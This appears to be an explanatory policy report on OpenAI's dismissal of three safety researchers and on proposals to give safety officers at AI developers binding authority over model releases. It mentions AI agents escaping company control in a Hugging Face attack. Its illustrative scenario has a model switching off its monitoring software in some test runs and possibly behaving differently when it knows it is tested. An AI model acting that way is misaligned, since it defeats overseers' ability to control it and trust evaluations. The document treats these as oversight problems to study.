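On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings, Hindustan Times reported.

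OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In its first statement, it said they had done so "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that on 9 October the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

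The researchers call the stated reason for their dismissal a pretext. They say they never shared confidential information outside the company and were not the source of The Information's story. Greenblatt also denies being the source. In their open letter, the researchers wrote that their contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

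They also say OpenAI gave them different explanations. Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the company cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked OpenAI to remove it almost a year earlier. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

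Balesni has not ruled out an innocent explanation. He later wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### What remains unknown

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that some of them used disappearing messages with Greenblatt, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. But OpenAI has not publicly said what information it accuses them of mishandling, when they allegedly did so, which rule they allegedly broke, or whether it found the source of the leak. The deleted messages could have supported either side, so their loss may make the dispute harder to settle.

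It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders, which Korbak said are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI's explanation would look stronger if it had dismissed colleagues who did this but had raised no concerns, and weaker if they had kept their jobs. A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. His firing is a precedent, but because he also contested the grounds, it doesn't settle which account of the 2026 dismissals is right.

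The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would test his claim. A research leader at OpenAI tried to reassure staff in an internal memo, writing that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not "terminate employees for raising concerns", KJZZ reported. Unlike TVA under its 2009 order, OpenAI doesn't have to consider how a dismissal will affect other employees.

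### Would SB 53 cover them?

The researchers would first have to show that they were covered employees. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack have a good argument, since they examined how agents had escaped the company's control. Wang's coverage may depend on her exact duties.

Their contacts with METR and Greenblatt are unlikely to count as protected reports, because neither was a government authority or someone with authority over them at OpenAI. Their internal warnings are more likely to qualify under the Act. Balesni says he took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member, and Korbak says he raised METR's access inside the company. But they would have to show that they disclosed a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 in these conversations. OpenAI could reply that a proposal about future model designs was a policy argument, not a report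 of a present danger.

If the researchers met that requirement and showed that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. It would probably have to disclose the details it has so far kept private, at least to the court.

### Legal and political steps since October

Safety researchers fired by OpenAI addressed a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. Their recommendations did not include getting their jobs back.

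On 29 October, the 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter set a deadline of 13 November, Constantin reported, but individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer.

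California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims the newspaper describes allege public nuisance and unfair business practices and do not concern the dismissals. The case could still reveal internal warnings about the tests, because the state can demand documents that a dismissed researcher would struggle to get.

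News coverage up to 1 December 2026 mentions no legal claim by Balesni, Korbak or Wang. They may have begun a private process such as arbitration, or decided not to bring a claim. They also have time to decide, since California generally allows three years to sue for breach of a statutory duty.

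## What would give a safety officer at an AI developer real authority?

Most current proposals would either make it safer for an AI developer's staff to report a danger or let the government stop a dangerous model. They would do less to help an employee who has to refuse to sign off on a launch planned for the next day.

### Safer reporting

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from four experts he convened after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. One recommendation is to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's current law, SB 53, protects a narrower group, partly because of late amendments that Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower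 Protections*. Under that change, a freelance tester could have a claim if a developer cancelled her contract because she reported a catastrophic danger.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover contractors and former employees. It would protect them when they report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger isn't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

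Both proposals would mainly improve the remedy for someone whose employer has already punished her. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch's *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), proposes broader protection. It would cover reports that employees, including safety staff, make as part of their jobs, which some American courts have refused to protect. A threat would count as retaliation even if the manager never carried it out. If a company dismissed someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation, and individual managers could face criminal penalties.

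Ganz and Koch would protect a refusal only when the order would break a law, rule or regulation. To claim protection, an evaluator who refuses to approve a lawful but dangerous release would need to have reported the danger as well.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

An internal audit department could give safety staff a better route to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chief audit executive who reports to the board and has access to the company's records. The auditors could examine release gates, which are the checks a model must pass before launch, and the controls on overriding them. They would probably notice if executives had overruled the safety officer four times in a year. But an audit usually comes after the decision, and approving releases isn't the auditor's job.

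Six companies promised to "self-police" in the White House accord of September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a safety officer couldn't use it to enforce a refusal.

OpenAI presented its 16 November agreements with four outside evaluators as part of its commitments under the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give such evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of that. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its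 own safety commitments.

Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An employee with the only copy of a worrying test result could therefore tell Apollo about it without the public ever learning what it was.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for future work. Rif Saurous of METR, another of the four, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Newsom's experts suggest that the state could license auditors and assign them to companies. This would make the auditors more independent, but it wouldn't give an employee the power to refuse.

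### Who would hold the veto?

Two proposals would require a named safety officer. In one, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants each large developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* recommends that development or deployment stop while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. This would help an officer who had raised the dispute, though the paper doesn't give the officer a veto.

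Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still a framework and not yet introduced as a bill, would require an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's earlier policy required its Responsible Scaling Officer's approval for training and release decisions. That came closer to giving an employee a veto, but the company could rewrite the policy.

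Other proposals also give the decision to the state. Newsom's experts would let California order an emergency shutdown. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

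A safety officer inside the company could have known about that test before it began. She could also act on a doubtful result the same afternoon, whereas a government department may not hear about it for days. This is the main argument for having a company officer even if the government also has the power to stop a model.

### An illustrative rule

This table sets out an illustrative rule, drawn mostly from existing provisions in other industries. "The officer" means the developer's designated safety person.

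| Part | What the rule would require | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The developer needs the officer's certificate before it starts a very large training run, tests a model that can act on outside systems, uses a model internally or releases it. The officer can also halt any of these. | The QP's batch certificate; the US radiation safety officer's power to stop unsafe operations |
| Standard | The model must meet the limits in a safety framework approved by the regulator, and the company must investigate every unexpected result. Only the regulator can relax a limit. | A medicine's marketing authorisation; the EU's Annex 16 on batch release |
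| Appointment and removal | The regulator can reject an unqualified candidate. The company can remove or dismiss the officer only for serious cause. | Section 70 of Germany's Radiation Protection Act, extended to protect the post as well as the job |
| Pay | A board committee sets the officer's pay without regard to launch dates or sales. | The US nuclear rule on independence from cost and schedule, extended to pay |
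| Regulator | The officer may contact the regulator at any time, and must do so if she and the board disagree about a certificate. | The US law on ODA unit members' contact with the FAA; the French responsible pharmacist's duty |
| Interference | Nobody may threaten the officer or give her conflicting duties. The regulator can bar a manager who deliberately does so from the industry. | The US ban on interference with ODA unit members; the international rule protecting ships' masters; the NRC's bans on individuals |
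| Dismissal | If she challenges her dismissal, her pay and shares continue until a court rules. | UK interim relief, without the early hearing on whether she is likely to win |
| Second officer | A second officer who wants to sign must answer the first one's reasons in writing. The regulator then has ten working days to object. | Annex 16's duty to investigate failed tests; Norway's referral of stopped work to the regulator |

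Suppose a developer's framework forbids a model from switching off the software that monitors it. In the final safety test, the model does so in 3 of 200 runs. The officer refuses to certify it for release.

The product director blames a fault in the test software and has his team repeat the test 50 times. Every run is clean, but a model that switches off its monitor in 1.5 percent of runs would still have a 47 percent chance of passing 50 in a row. The team would need about 305 clean runs to reduce that chance to 1 percent. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model behaves the same when it can tell it is being tested.

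The director then proposes changing the limit from no runs to "fewer than 2 percent of runs". At Watts Bar, a manager made a similar change to a start-up step and approved it himself. Here the director has to ask the regulator to approve the change and explain why a limit the company proposed in June no longer makes sense in October.

He could also go to the second officer. If she finds that the test software crashed in all three runs and the model did nothing, she can write this down and sign. If she can explain only two of the three, her answer will show that one remains unexplained, and the regulator will have it alongside the first officer's refusal.

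If the regulator doesn't respond within ten working days, the second officer's certificate takes effect. Similarly, a federal bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension, and let the company deploy the model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A deadline keeps a slow regulator from turning a disagreement into an indefinite ban, but a regulator that is short of staff may let disputed models through without reading the file.

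Suppose the director tells the first officer that she will be dismissed by Christmas unless she changes her mind. He has broken the ban on interference even if she ignores him. If the company dismisses her in January for "a breakdown of trust", it has to prove serious cause, and she doesn't have to prove its motive.

This matters because motives are hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the illustrative rule, a court would still have to decide whether the accusation was true and serious enough to justify dismissal, but it wouldn't have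 to determine her managers' motives.

### Few agreed pass marks

David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI before resigning, argues that AI companies should learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. But those industries' rules for protecting safety officers may not all work for AI, because those officers usually have something definite to check.

A QP checks a batch against its marketing authorisation, and an aircraft technician checks a repair against approved maintenance data. California's law, by contrast, relies on AI companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. An officer who certifies compliance with the company's own framework may therefore be certifying very little. Newsom's experts want the state to set baseline standards instead, according to Random Lengths News.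 ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards and review them regularly.

Even a regulator can't set a good limit if nobody knows what a dangerous result looks like. Anthropic had this problem with its capability levels. For some risks, the officer could at first certify only things that are easier to check: that the team ran every required test, that monitoring works, and that someone can shut the model down. The aircraft technician's certificate is partly like this, since it confirms that the organisation has done the work ordered. But a model can pass all these checks and still be dangerous.

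The certificate may also go out of date. Gomez and colleagues judge that the value of testing a model declines quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. The certificate should therefore have an expiry date, and the officer should be able to withdraw it earlier if new evidence appears.

### No professional register

Unlike QPs and reactor operators, AI safety officers need no registration or licence. A regulator could assess candidates individually, but without an agreed qualification it might approve anyone with a senior job at a well-known developer.

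The officer also has a weaker argument for refusing than a reactor operator does, because she has no licence to lose. If she signs a bad certificate, she might lose her job and find another at a rival the next month. A regulator could keep a public list of approved officers and suspend people from it, but it would need a clear standard to judge them fairly, which is difficult without pass marks.

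California has created a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. This could help develop a profession, and some of its members might later become safety officers. But the registry covers outside auditors, so it doesn't yet help a regulator judge a company's employee.

### Trade secrets

A safety officer can't responsibly certify a model without being able to inspect both its training data and its monitoring logs. AI developers do have good reasons to control who sees this evidence. They guard their training methods closely, and a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model.

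Gomez and colleagues describe the same conflict for internal auditors: access to technical information improves their work but increases the security risk. They suggest options such as giving people different levels of access and using "clean rooms", which are secure settings for viewing sensitive material. Giving access to an officer who works for the company is easier than giving it to an outside evaluator, since the company already trusts some of its employees with this information.

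The NRC's ban on gagging clauses shows that commercial secrecy need not prevent contact with the regulator. An AI regulator would need secure systems and staff who understood what the officer sent them. ARI proposes a permanent team to examine developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. An officer could then call someone who already knew the company.

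Contact with outside evaluators is harder to protect. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 arose from a dispute about what they had shared with outsiders. The illustrative rule protects only contact with the regulator. That gives the officer a clear boundary but doesn't protect a researcher who goes to METR because they think METR would understand the danger better than the government.

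### Pay in shares

Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent comes from shares or similar awards, according to Ganz and Koch. If a dismissed officer on that pay waited 18 months for a ruling, she would miss roughly $370,000 to $480,000 in shares, even if their price never rose. American courts would probably let her recover the value of those shares, but the whistleblower statutes don't explicitly mention lost shares. Ganz and Koch want legislators to add them.

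In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but an officer deciding whether to block a launch can't count on such coverage to protect her shares.

Shares also affect the officer's judgement while she still has her job. Suppose she owns $20 million of them and expects a delayed launch to reduce the price by 3 percent. Refusing to approve the launch would cost her $600,000, so she would have a reason to approve it even if nobody threatened her. To prevent this, the company would have to pay her in cash and make her either sell the shares she already owned or place them with a trustee who would sell them and invest the money elsewhere.

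Great wealth can also make someone more independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) estimates that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each when Anthropic went public in November 2026. An officer who had sold shares worth that much would have little reason to fear losing her salary. But her junior colleagues might fear losing theirs, and she depends on them to tell her about bad test results.

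Some of those colleagues may be in the United States on a work visa that depends on their employer. Ganz and Koch propose letting such employees stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Without this protection, a dismissed tester might have to leave the country before her case begins.

### Can one person be trusted with it?

A legal power to refuse helps an officer who wants to use it, but it doesn't guarantee that an officer will, because a company can choose someone loyal to it or wear down someone independent. The shift manager at Watts Bar gave in to pressure, while the Boeing unit members in the FAA's 2020 cases did not.

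The officer may also be wrong. The illustrative rule reduces this risk by adding a second officer, much as an American quality control unit does by having several members. It also requires a written answer, so that the company can't use the second officer merely to avoid the first.

A company could still appoint two officers who defer to management. Internal auditors might notice that neither had refused anything in three years, though this could also mean that the models were safe. To tell which, the regulator would have to read some of the approved files as well as the disputed ones.

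### What would a veto cost?

Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and the dispute delays it by two weeks. If the company loses that revenue for good, the delay costs $70 million. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an accident that would do $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's law, by at least 7 percentage points. For an accident that would do $50 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.14 points is enough.

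A veto over every minor defect could therefore do more harm than good. This is a reason to limit the veto to the catastrophic risks in the framework, and to decisions about very large training runs, risky tests, internal use and releases. The officer would make far fewer decisions than a QP, since major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. But each decision would involve much more money, so she should expect more pressure over it.

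In practice, some of the revenue would only arrive later, and a delay can be much shorter, as it would have been at Watts Bar. Other industries don't publish enough about successful refusals to show how often a veto causes a long and needless delay. The European survey of QPs suggests that they may also make the opposite mistake and certify a problem batch to avoid a shortage.

Delay can also hurt the public. If a company holds back a model that finds software flaws, hospitals that could have used it to fix their systems stay exposed for longer. A veto at one company may send customers to a competitor with lower standards. EU medicines law largely avoids this problem by requiring a Qualified Person (QP) for every manufacturer, and for medicines imported from outside the EU. A country could likewise require a certificate for every powerful model sold there, wherever the developer trained it,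 but it couldn't easily control what a foreign company did with a model in its own laboratory.

### Does the chief executive still answer for the decision?

If a safety officer signs the certificate, the chief executive could claim to have relied on the expert. Something similar happened at Watts Bar, where TVA's only remaining fine was for what the shift manager told investigators, not for the pressure from above.

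In European aviation, the accountable manager remains responsible for funding maintenance, even though an engineer signs the release. Jayapal's framework would have AI executives sign their own certificates.

An AI developer could require the safety officer to sign a statement that the model met the standard, and the chief executive to sign one that the officer had received the staff, computing time and test results she asked for. The chief executive would also list any request the company had turned down. If the model later caused harm, investigators could tell whether the officer had missed the problem or the chief executive had refused to pay for the test that would have found it.
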